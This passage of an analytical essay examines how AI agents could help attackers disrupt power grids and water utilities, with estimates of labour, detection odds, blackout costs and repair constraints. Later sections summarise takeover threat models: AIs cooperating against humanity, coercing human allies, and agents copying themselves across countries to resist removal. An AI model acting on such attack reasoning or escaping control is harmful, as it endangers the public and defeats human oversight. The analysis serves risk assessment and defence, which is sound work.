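If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the attack would take 30 people a year without AI, which is the scale of a state agency, and three people with it, which is the scale of a small gang. But if agents cannot speed up 100 of the hours at each site, the attacker still needs between seven and eight people, and the site work would take at least 10,000 hours however fast the AI was.

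Learning how a particular plant is engineered is probably the part of an attack that is hardest to automate. Gauges, springs and hand-set limits do not appear on any network, and after Triton, Dragos doubted that attackers could learn enough about them remotely. There may be less reason for that doubt now, because many companies keep drawings and maintenance records on office computers, and a model can read thousands of pages in the time an engineer needs for one manual.

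AI makes the least difference to attacks that already took little effort. The 2026 campaigns against American water utilities and French freezers took almost no work at each site, because the equipment was open to the internet. AI makes more difference against targets such as high-voltage substations, where attackers have had to spend months in each company's network.

Agents may also make fewer of the mistakes that have saved defenders. In the 2016 attack near Kyiv, the attackers sent commands meant for protective relays to the wrong addresses. In Poland, the attackers' tools skipped the remaining devices in a group after one failure. An agent that checks its results and tries another route, as Claude did at the Pacific Northwest laboratory, might have overcome both problems. Some of the good outcomes in earlier attacks are therefore weaker evidence about how future attacks will turn out.

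AI changes little about what happens after a successful break-in. In the Polish calculation, an attacker still has to stop 75 farms running at full output to use up a reserve of 3,000 MW, however easily an agent can get into each one. A full water tower supplies a town for the same number of hours whether a person or a program stopped the pump. An agent cannot turn a valve that has no motor or network connection, or stop a worker from turning it by hand.

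A relay protects equipment from a software-only attacker only if nobody can change its settings over the network. Old mechanical relays take no commands from a network, so AI makes them no easier to attack. Many newer relays are small computers that engineers can adjust remotely, and attackers disabled some of these in Poland without expert AI.

### Attacking many sites at once and slowing the repair

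An attacker can make reserve capacity less useful by causing many failures at once. Operators have no time to replace losses that all come within a minute, and a crew that can restart six substations in turn cannot be at all six together. GovAI thought the work of coordinating many intrusions held back the largest attacks. If AI agents can do that work, defenders lose the time between failures that they have relied on in most real attacks.

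Preparing a simultaneous attack has a cost of its own, because the attacker has to stay hidden at every site until the last one is ready. Suppose an attacker is inside 100 sites, and each day there is a 0.1% chance at each site that somebody notices. The chance of staying hidden everywhere for d days is

0.999^(100 × d).

The chance of going unnoticed is about 5% for a 30-day wait and about 74% for a three-day wait. Agents that shorten the preparation from a month to a few days would therefore help an attacker even if they were no stealthier than people. If they were easier to detect, the advantage could disappear. With a 1% daily chance of detection at each site, the attacker would have only a 5% chance of going unnoticed for three days.

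The calculation treats detection at each site as independent, but for agents it may not be. A hundred copies of one model with the same tools will tend to leave similar traces, so a warning from one utility can help others find the other copies, causing a common-cause failure for the attacker. A company that provides a model over the internet can also cut off an attacker's account mid-operation, but nobody can do that to a copy of an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computers.

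Agents could also interfere with repairs. They could break in again after each restart, erase saved programs or flood a company with false alarms, and unlike operators they would not tire. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 did some of this, and crews got around it by driving to the substations. Once a crew has disconnected a pump's controller from the network and switched the pump to manual operation, an agent can do nothing more to the pump. Interference is therefore most harmful where staff cannot run the equipment by hand, or are too few to do so for more than a few days.

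Outside help could run short as well. The Legal 500 notes that a surge of AI-driven attacks can leave companies waiting for the specialists who investigate and repair break-ins. Towns that share an integrator might likewise have to wait for its technicians. A utility that can reload its own PLCs, as Braham did, depends less on outside help.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages. They know their own equipment, can test it without hiding, and can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Staff who can rebuild an attack in three hours, as in the Pacific Northwest experiment, can try a dozen safeguards in the time one used to take. In the same MeriTalk article, John Harmon of the security firm Elastic said that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after first infecting a computer. Few human teams can react that fast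 at night, so some automatic defence seems unavoidable.

An automatic defence is riskier at a plant than in an office, where wrongly blocking a laptop affects one employee. If a defensive agent wrongly cuts off a pumping station's controller, it may cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Forescout advises companies to keep people in charge of safety-critical decisions for now, and to settle in advance which actions an automatic system may take and how staff can reverse them.

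AI helps defenders most where someone has time to use it. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes John Watters, of the security firm iCounter, on utilities where one person runs everything from email to the PLCs. Gary Barlet of Illumio, which sells software for containing break-ins, said that expecting a small utility to face automated attacks alone "simply isn't a fair fight". Small water utilities probably can't keep pace with attackers, although each serves few people. Large grid companies probably can, which matters because an attack on them could start cascading failures.

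Attackers also benefit from a new model the day they get it, whereas a utility may have to wait months to update a controller because it has to test the change and stop the equipment to install it. Physical safeguards such as relief valves and on-site timers take time to install too, but those that worked against the hackers of 2026 will work the same way against later hackers, so they don't need updating whenever a better model appears.

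Watters wants governments to fund shared detection tools and regional teams so that each small utility does not have to build its own defence. This would probably help these utilities more than another alert, provided the tools only monitor equipment. If a tool could also send commands to the controllers, an intruder who took it over could reach every utility in the region at once.

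## What a catastrophic attack on a power grid would require

AI agents could help a small group break into many utilities at once, but to cause a national catastrophe the group would also have to keep the power off for days while operators tried to restore it. In July 2026 Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI published an estimate that a $100 billion attack on the American grid would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. The North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian one of 2025 each affected about half that many people, and most of them had power again within a day or so.

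### Ten thousand times the record

If 100 million people lost power for a week, the outage would total 16.8 billion person-hours. The December 2015 attack in Ukraine caused about 1.7 million, assuming 2.5 people per customer and a three-hour outage for everyone affected.

The ratio is about 10,000, which agrees with GovAI's "four orders of magnitude". It would be about 5,000 if everyone had lost power for six hours, the longest outage in the reports.

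A cost of $100 billion over 16.8 billion person-hours without power is about $6 per person-hour. That rate fits the 2003 blackout well, since published estimates of its cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

| Blackout | Person-hours lost | Cost at $6 per person-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 1.7 million | $10 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 500 million | $3 billion |
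| North America, 2003 | 1.2 billion | $7 billion |
| $100 billion attack | 16.8 billion | $100 billion |

The cost of a blackout probably rises as it goes on, because water towers run dry and hospital generators run short of fuel. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), and left people without electricity for months. Only about 3.3 million people lived there. Wind and floods did much of that damage, but the case suggests that an attack that blacked out one region for months could be extremely expensive.

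Repairs are a small part of the cost of a short blackout. *GRID-MRI* estimates that a simulated collapse, with supply returning steadily over 18 hours, would cost €594 million. Lost supply accounts for €547 million of that and new equipment for only €31.5 million. On the same assumptions, a week-long recovery would raise the cost of lost supply to about €5.1 billion.

### Lloyd's and the fifty generators

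*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a similar scenario. Attackers damage 50 generators and black out 15 eastern states and Washington, DC, an area with 93 million people. Insurance Journal gives the cost as $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

These figures look much higher than GovAI's, but the blackouts are about the same size. In the middle of the three versions, half the power is back after three days and 90% after three weeks. If the recovery were steady between those points, the average person affected would be without power for 7.7 days, or 17 billion person-hours in total. The direct losses in that version are about $130 billion, and the $544 billion total also includes knock-on economic effects over five years.

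The scenario's engineering assumptions are more favorable to the attackers. In it, the 50 generators supply 18,000 MW, about 15 times the capacity of the Polish wind and solar farms, and losing them blacks out the whole region. Losing that much supply at once would disrupt the grid much more than the line failures of 2003 did, but some areas would probably still keep power as islands, as they did then.

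Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's gave the attack a "benchmark return period" of 200 years, which would mean a 5% chance in any decade. Insurers commonly check that they could pay for a once-in-200-years loss, so the figure probably reflects that convention more than a forecast. Insurers would have faced claims of up to $71 billion.

### Breaking equipment that takes years to replace

Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause a blackout this long. In one, attackers physically damage critical grid equipment and can then leave, because the grid stays short of power until replacements arrive.

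Large transformers are the usual worry. They weigh 200 to 400 tons and are about the size of a small house, according to *Solar Storms*, an essay on the sun's threat to grids. Manufacturers design each one for the voltage, power rating and other electrical properties of its site, and for the limits of the bridges and tunnels on the way there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that replacement can take years. The engineer Joe Weiss estimated that replacing machines damaged as in the Aurora test would take at least nine months.

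The United States has about 55,000 transmission substations, but most of their transformers cannot replace one another. Utilities keep some spares and can lend them, but a spare helps only if it suits the site and can be delivered there. North America has about 30 of the special rail cars that carry the heaviest transformers. Moving one of these transformers takes months of planning, and the trip can last weeks. If each delivery occupied a car for six weeks, the fleet could move five transformers a week, so replacing 100 would take 20 weeks even if all the spares were already in storage.

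A grid with broken transformers does not have to stay dark, though, because operators can route power around them and ration what is left. Ukraine has been doing this under far heavier attack than any hacker has managed. Power Magazine reports 1,225 attacks on its energy system in 2025, more than in the previous three years together. On 8 November 2025, Russia fired 450 drones and 45 missiles at 25 locations, about 20 weapons per location, and cut power across five regions. Twenty-five targets is at the low end of what van der Merwe thinks a $100 billion attack would need.

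Rationing can also cause a large total loss of power. If 100 million people each lost power for eight hours a day, the total would reach 16.8 billion person-hours in three weeks, the same as if they had all gone without power for one week. Rationing would do less harm than the week-long blackout, because people could cook, charge phones and pump water while the power was on.

Nobody is known to have destroyed a large grid transformer through a network. The centrifuges at Natanz and the compressors in an Israeli food plant, which cyberattacks did damage, were much smaller machines.

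### Starting a cascade and keeping it going

The other way is to start a cascading failure and then prevent operators from restarting the grid. The grid itself might greatly amplify the initial attack. In *GRID-MRI*, simulated attacks on six or nine solar plants at once did about four times as much harm as the sum of attacks on single plants would suggest.

Keeping the power off is harder than cutting it. Spain restored its grid in 16 hours. Alvaro Cardenas of UC Santa Cruz thinks a system-wide collapse caused by attackers would leave a country without power for several days, but less than a week.

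An invented example shows why the last few days are so difficult. Suppose crews regain half of the blocked substations every day, by disconnecting the controls and operating the breakers by hand. An attacker who needs 20 substations still blocked after seven days has to begin with

20 × 2⁷ = 2,560,

or nearly 5% of all the transmission substations in the country. The alternative is to break in again as fast as the crews clear each site, and a crew that has unplugged the controller has closed that route.

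The halving assumption may be too favorable to the defenders. Crews would work more slowly if they distrusted their equipment, as Colonial Pipeline's staff did in 2021, and much more slowly if attackers had wrecked a few machines and nobody knew which would be next. An attack that combines physical damage with interference therefore seems more plausible than one that relies on either alone.

### Why coordination is the main constraint

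GovAI sees the bottleneck as coordinating many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Attackers have to get into each company, understand its protection equipment, and work out which losses the grid could not absorb that day. All of it has to be ready at the same time.

In the Lloyd's scenario, attackers damage 50 generators. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, only 10% of the targeted generators had to fail, so the attackers were targeting about 500. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 500 attempts would damage at least 50 generators only about half the time, and the attackers would need about 600 attempts to be 90% sure. Staying hidden at 500 sites would be even harder. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being discovered each day, the whole operation would go unnoticed for a week only 3% of the time.

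Large states have the people to carry out a catastrophic grid attack and most criminal groups don't, but AI agents might do the work of those people. The ARTEX break-ins of 2026 were nothing like taking control of substations, but agents seem to be loosening van der Merwe's main constraint faster than any other. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that defenders may be unable to afford the strongest models for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can spend the same money on one weak spot.

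He nevertheless advises AI developers and regulators against building costly safeguards around the $100 billion scenario, because an AI that let unskilled people black out a third of the country would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. This seems right as advice about warning thresholds, but it is less reassuring about the grid, because it relies on the expectation that warning signs should appear in other fields first.

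He suggests watching for $10 billion attacks, which he considers qualitatively easier. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion is about 1.7 billion person-hours, or 70 million people without power for one day. The 2003 blackout came fairly close to that by accident. An attacker aiming for this level could start a cascade and skip the hardest part, which is keeping operators from restoring the grid at their normal pace.

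Without a cascading failure, it would take a long outage to cause even $10 billion in losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attack by a leading state that cuts off 3 to 5 GW of demand and about a million customers. With 2.5 people per customer, the outage would have to last four weeks to cause $10 billion in losses, and five or six days to cause $2 billion.

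The same check is useful for companies' claims. The security firm Centrii simulated an attack in Texas that would cost between $12 billion and $65 billion, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). The lower figure corresponds to all 30 million Texans losing power for almost three days, which is bad but imaginable. The upper figure would mean all of them losing power for 15 days.

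### Volt Typhoon

The best public evidence that a state is preparing for an attack like this concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese government. The agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years and was probably positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. Energy-Storage.news' *Single 100MW BESS outage could cause a US$1.2 million monthly loss* reports that the group's targets include electricity companies, according to Dragos, which tracks it as Voltzite.

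Staying hidden for five years in some networks does not prove that a state could hide anywhere for as long as it liked. If each site had a 0.1% daily chance of being discovered, about one in six would still be undiscovered after five years, so a group that enters many networks should expect to last that long in some of them. Hiding in all of them is harder, and investigators did find this campaign, though they may have found only some of it.

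Attackers who get into a utility's office network are also still far from knowing how to break its transformers. The agencies have not published a count of the sites where the group could operate equipment. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* argues that in 2025 hostile groups moved from holding access to preparing to cause physical effects. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, though in the past it has been careful about what it could not show.

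Volt Typhoon did no known damage in all that time, which fits the idea that capable states are holding back. It is also what we would see if the group had not yet been able to do any. The large attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reflects the idea of restraint. Its attackers want an option they can use quickly in a crisis, and they deliberately keep the damage below the level that would certainly bring retaliation. A state with that aim would have little use for a $100 billion blackout. Volt Typhoon is therefore good evidence of patience and intent, but only modest evidence that China could keep 100 million people without power for a week.

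### Lewis and Weiss on catastrophe

James Lewis, who made the redundancy argument in 2002, returned to it in August 2020 in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*. He wrote that there had never been a catastrophic cyberattack, meaning one that caused mass casualties and destruction. Modern economies offer many targets in many configurations, and people compensate for damage and quickly repair it. Most attackers lack the skill to cause a catastrophe, and the few states that have it would face devastating retaliation.

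Lewis took his evidence about repair from the American survey of strategic bombing in the Second World War, which his earlier paper covers more fully. German industrial production rose for two years under the bombing, and the survey concluded that no essential industry stayed out of action after a single attack and that "persistent re-attack was necessary." Lewis thought hackers would struggle to re-attack, because victims close the hole that let them in. The passage he quotes also mentions the "eventual collapse" of the German economy, so the lesson depends on whether the attacker can keep attacking.

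The number of targets can be a misleading measure of redundancy. Of the 54,064 American water systems cited in 2002, 353 (fewer than 1%) served 44% of the population. A small number of substations probably also carry much more than their share of the load. The 2003 blackout led to about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone, contrary to the claim that nobody died.

Weiss replied two weeks later in Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020). He accepted that repairs are quick when the equipment survives, as in 2003, but said that transformers, generators and large motors take a long time to replace. He also thought it "imprudent to infer from peacetime precedents" what cyberattacks would do in a war.

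Both points are strong. Lewis had called simultaneous attacks an operational challenge, and Weiss also replied that the attacks need not be simultaneous. That reply fails for a cascade, which depends on losses arriving faster than operators can adjust, but it works for physical damage. A transformer broken in March still has not been replaced in May, and utilities that expect to be attacked next will be reluctant to lend their spares.

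His examples are much weaker. He counted more than 1,500 deaths from control-system incidents but conceded that most were unintentional. He described a 2011 train collision in China as a malicious attack, although the official Chinese investigation blamed badly designed signalling equipment. He also stated as fact that China had put hidden access into large transformers sold to American utilities, but the American government has never published the evidence.

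### What the wars of 2026 add

Weiss's objection could not be tested for the United States in 2020, because the country had not yet fought a war with a state that hacks infrastructure. Lewis had written that Iran might one day cause major damage by cyberattack, but only once it had decided on a major armed conflict. The United States and Iran went to war in 2026, and officials suspect or accuse Iran of attacking the American water utilities, a small British power plant and the French refrigerators. None of these attacks took down a large part of any grid.

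Lewis was right about the size of the harm, at least from Iran. He was less right about who would be careful, since attackers hit shops in France even though France was not fighting Iran. The war also provides little evidence about Russia or China, which have better hackers and have not fought the United States.

Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) treats the Caracas blackout as a warning of what could happen in America. If the anonymous officials are right, the blackout shows a capable state using a grid attack in a military operation, but the attackers also had troops on the ground and wanted a short outage.

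Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts, found no significant unrest after them and noted that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, accept that the effects have so far been temporary but argue that AI will change this.

Changes to the grid could make a catastrophic attack harder or easier. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) predicts that solar panels and batteries will multiply the targets an attacker would have to disrupt. That holds only if they aren't all controlled through a few manufacturers' servers. Meanwhile, spare capacity is shrinking. Bloomberg's *Half of Americans at High Risk of Power Shortfalls Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that as many as 151 million Americans are at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, according to the grid's reliability regulator. With less in reserve,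 an attacker would need to disrupt fewer targets when the grid is already strained.

### An attacker with unlimited labour

If coordination is the main constraint, a very large number of capable AIs would remove it. Holden Karnofsky makes the general argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He supposes that AIs can do any remote work about as well as humans, and that for some reason they cooperate against humanity. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

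He offers a comparison to people who doubt that software without a body could be dangerous. If hundreds of millions of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, we would be worried. He thinks we should worry about AIs for the same reason.

If 200 million copies of an AI system worked on an attack, a shortage of labour would surely no longer protect the grid. In the cost model, attacking 100 sites with ten designs took 60,000 hours of work, which is about one second per copy, although the work couldn't really be divided that finely. The grid would still be protected by the time that some steps take however many workers there are, the chance of discovery, and everything at a substation that can't be reached over a network.

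Besides acting over the internet, Karnofsky's AIs recruit human allies by persuasion, payment or threats, operate robots and military equipment, and build up property of their own. An AI that can send a person to a substation is no longer limited by having nobody on site. But unlike a human attacker, an AI runs on servers that need electricity, so a long national blackout would threaten it too unless it had secure power elsewhere. Karnofsky's AIs would presumably arrange that before attacking.

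### Backups without computers

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that states will build autonomous AI agents to attack power, fuel and water systems, and may lose control of one. Such an agent could copy itself across many machines in many countries. Redundancy and geographic distribution would then protect the attacker, because removing some copies would leave the rest working.

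They admit that running a large model in pieces across scattered computers would be slow and easier to notice, but call this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They doubt a ban would help, because inspectors could hardly verify it.

Their recommendations include dividing networks into separate segments and keeping equipment and procedures that work without computers, such as manual overrides, manual signalling, non-digital copies of critical records, and recovery plans that need no network. They acknowledge that none of this is new. Operators have often skipped these measures because of the cost or because they trusted their digital defences.

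For a power grid, these measures would help against both kinds of week-long blackout. A mechanical relay that takes no commands can keep a transformer from destroying itself. Paper switching plans and radios with their own power supply would let crews restart the grid while intruders were still in the control rooms. The plans and radios could not stop a cascade, which is over in minutes or seconds, and they would be useless without people who had practised with them. Mechanical relays need more maintenance than digital ones.

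Equipping all 55,000 substations against such an attack would cost $5.5 billion if each cost $100,000, a figure used here only for illustration. If the chance of a $100 billion attack were 1 in 200 each year, the expected loss would be $500 million a year, and the programme would take 11 years to pay for itself even if it removed the whole risk. Equipping only the 1,000 most important substations and the plants that can restart a dead grid would cost perhaps a fiftieth as much. It would probably remove much more than a fiftieth of the risk if engineers chose the sites using a model of power flows rather than a map.

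Households can also keep backups. After the attack on the French refrigerators, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption with stored water, cash and backup power. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* notes that nothing indicates such an attack is imminent, and that some of the equipment he suggests costs thousands of dollars. Stored water costs very little and would probably matter most in a long blackout.
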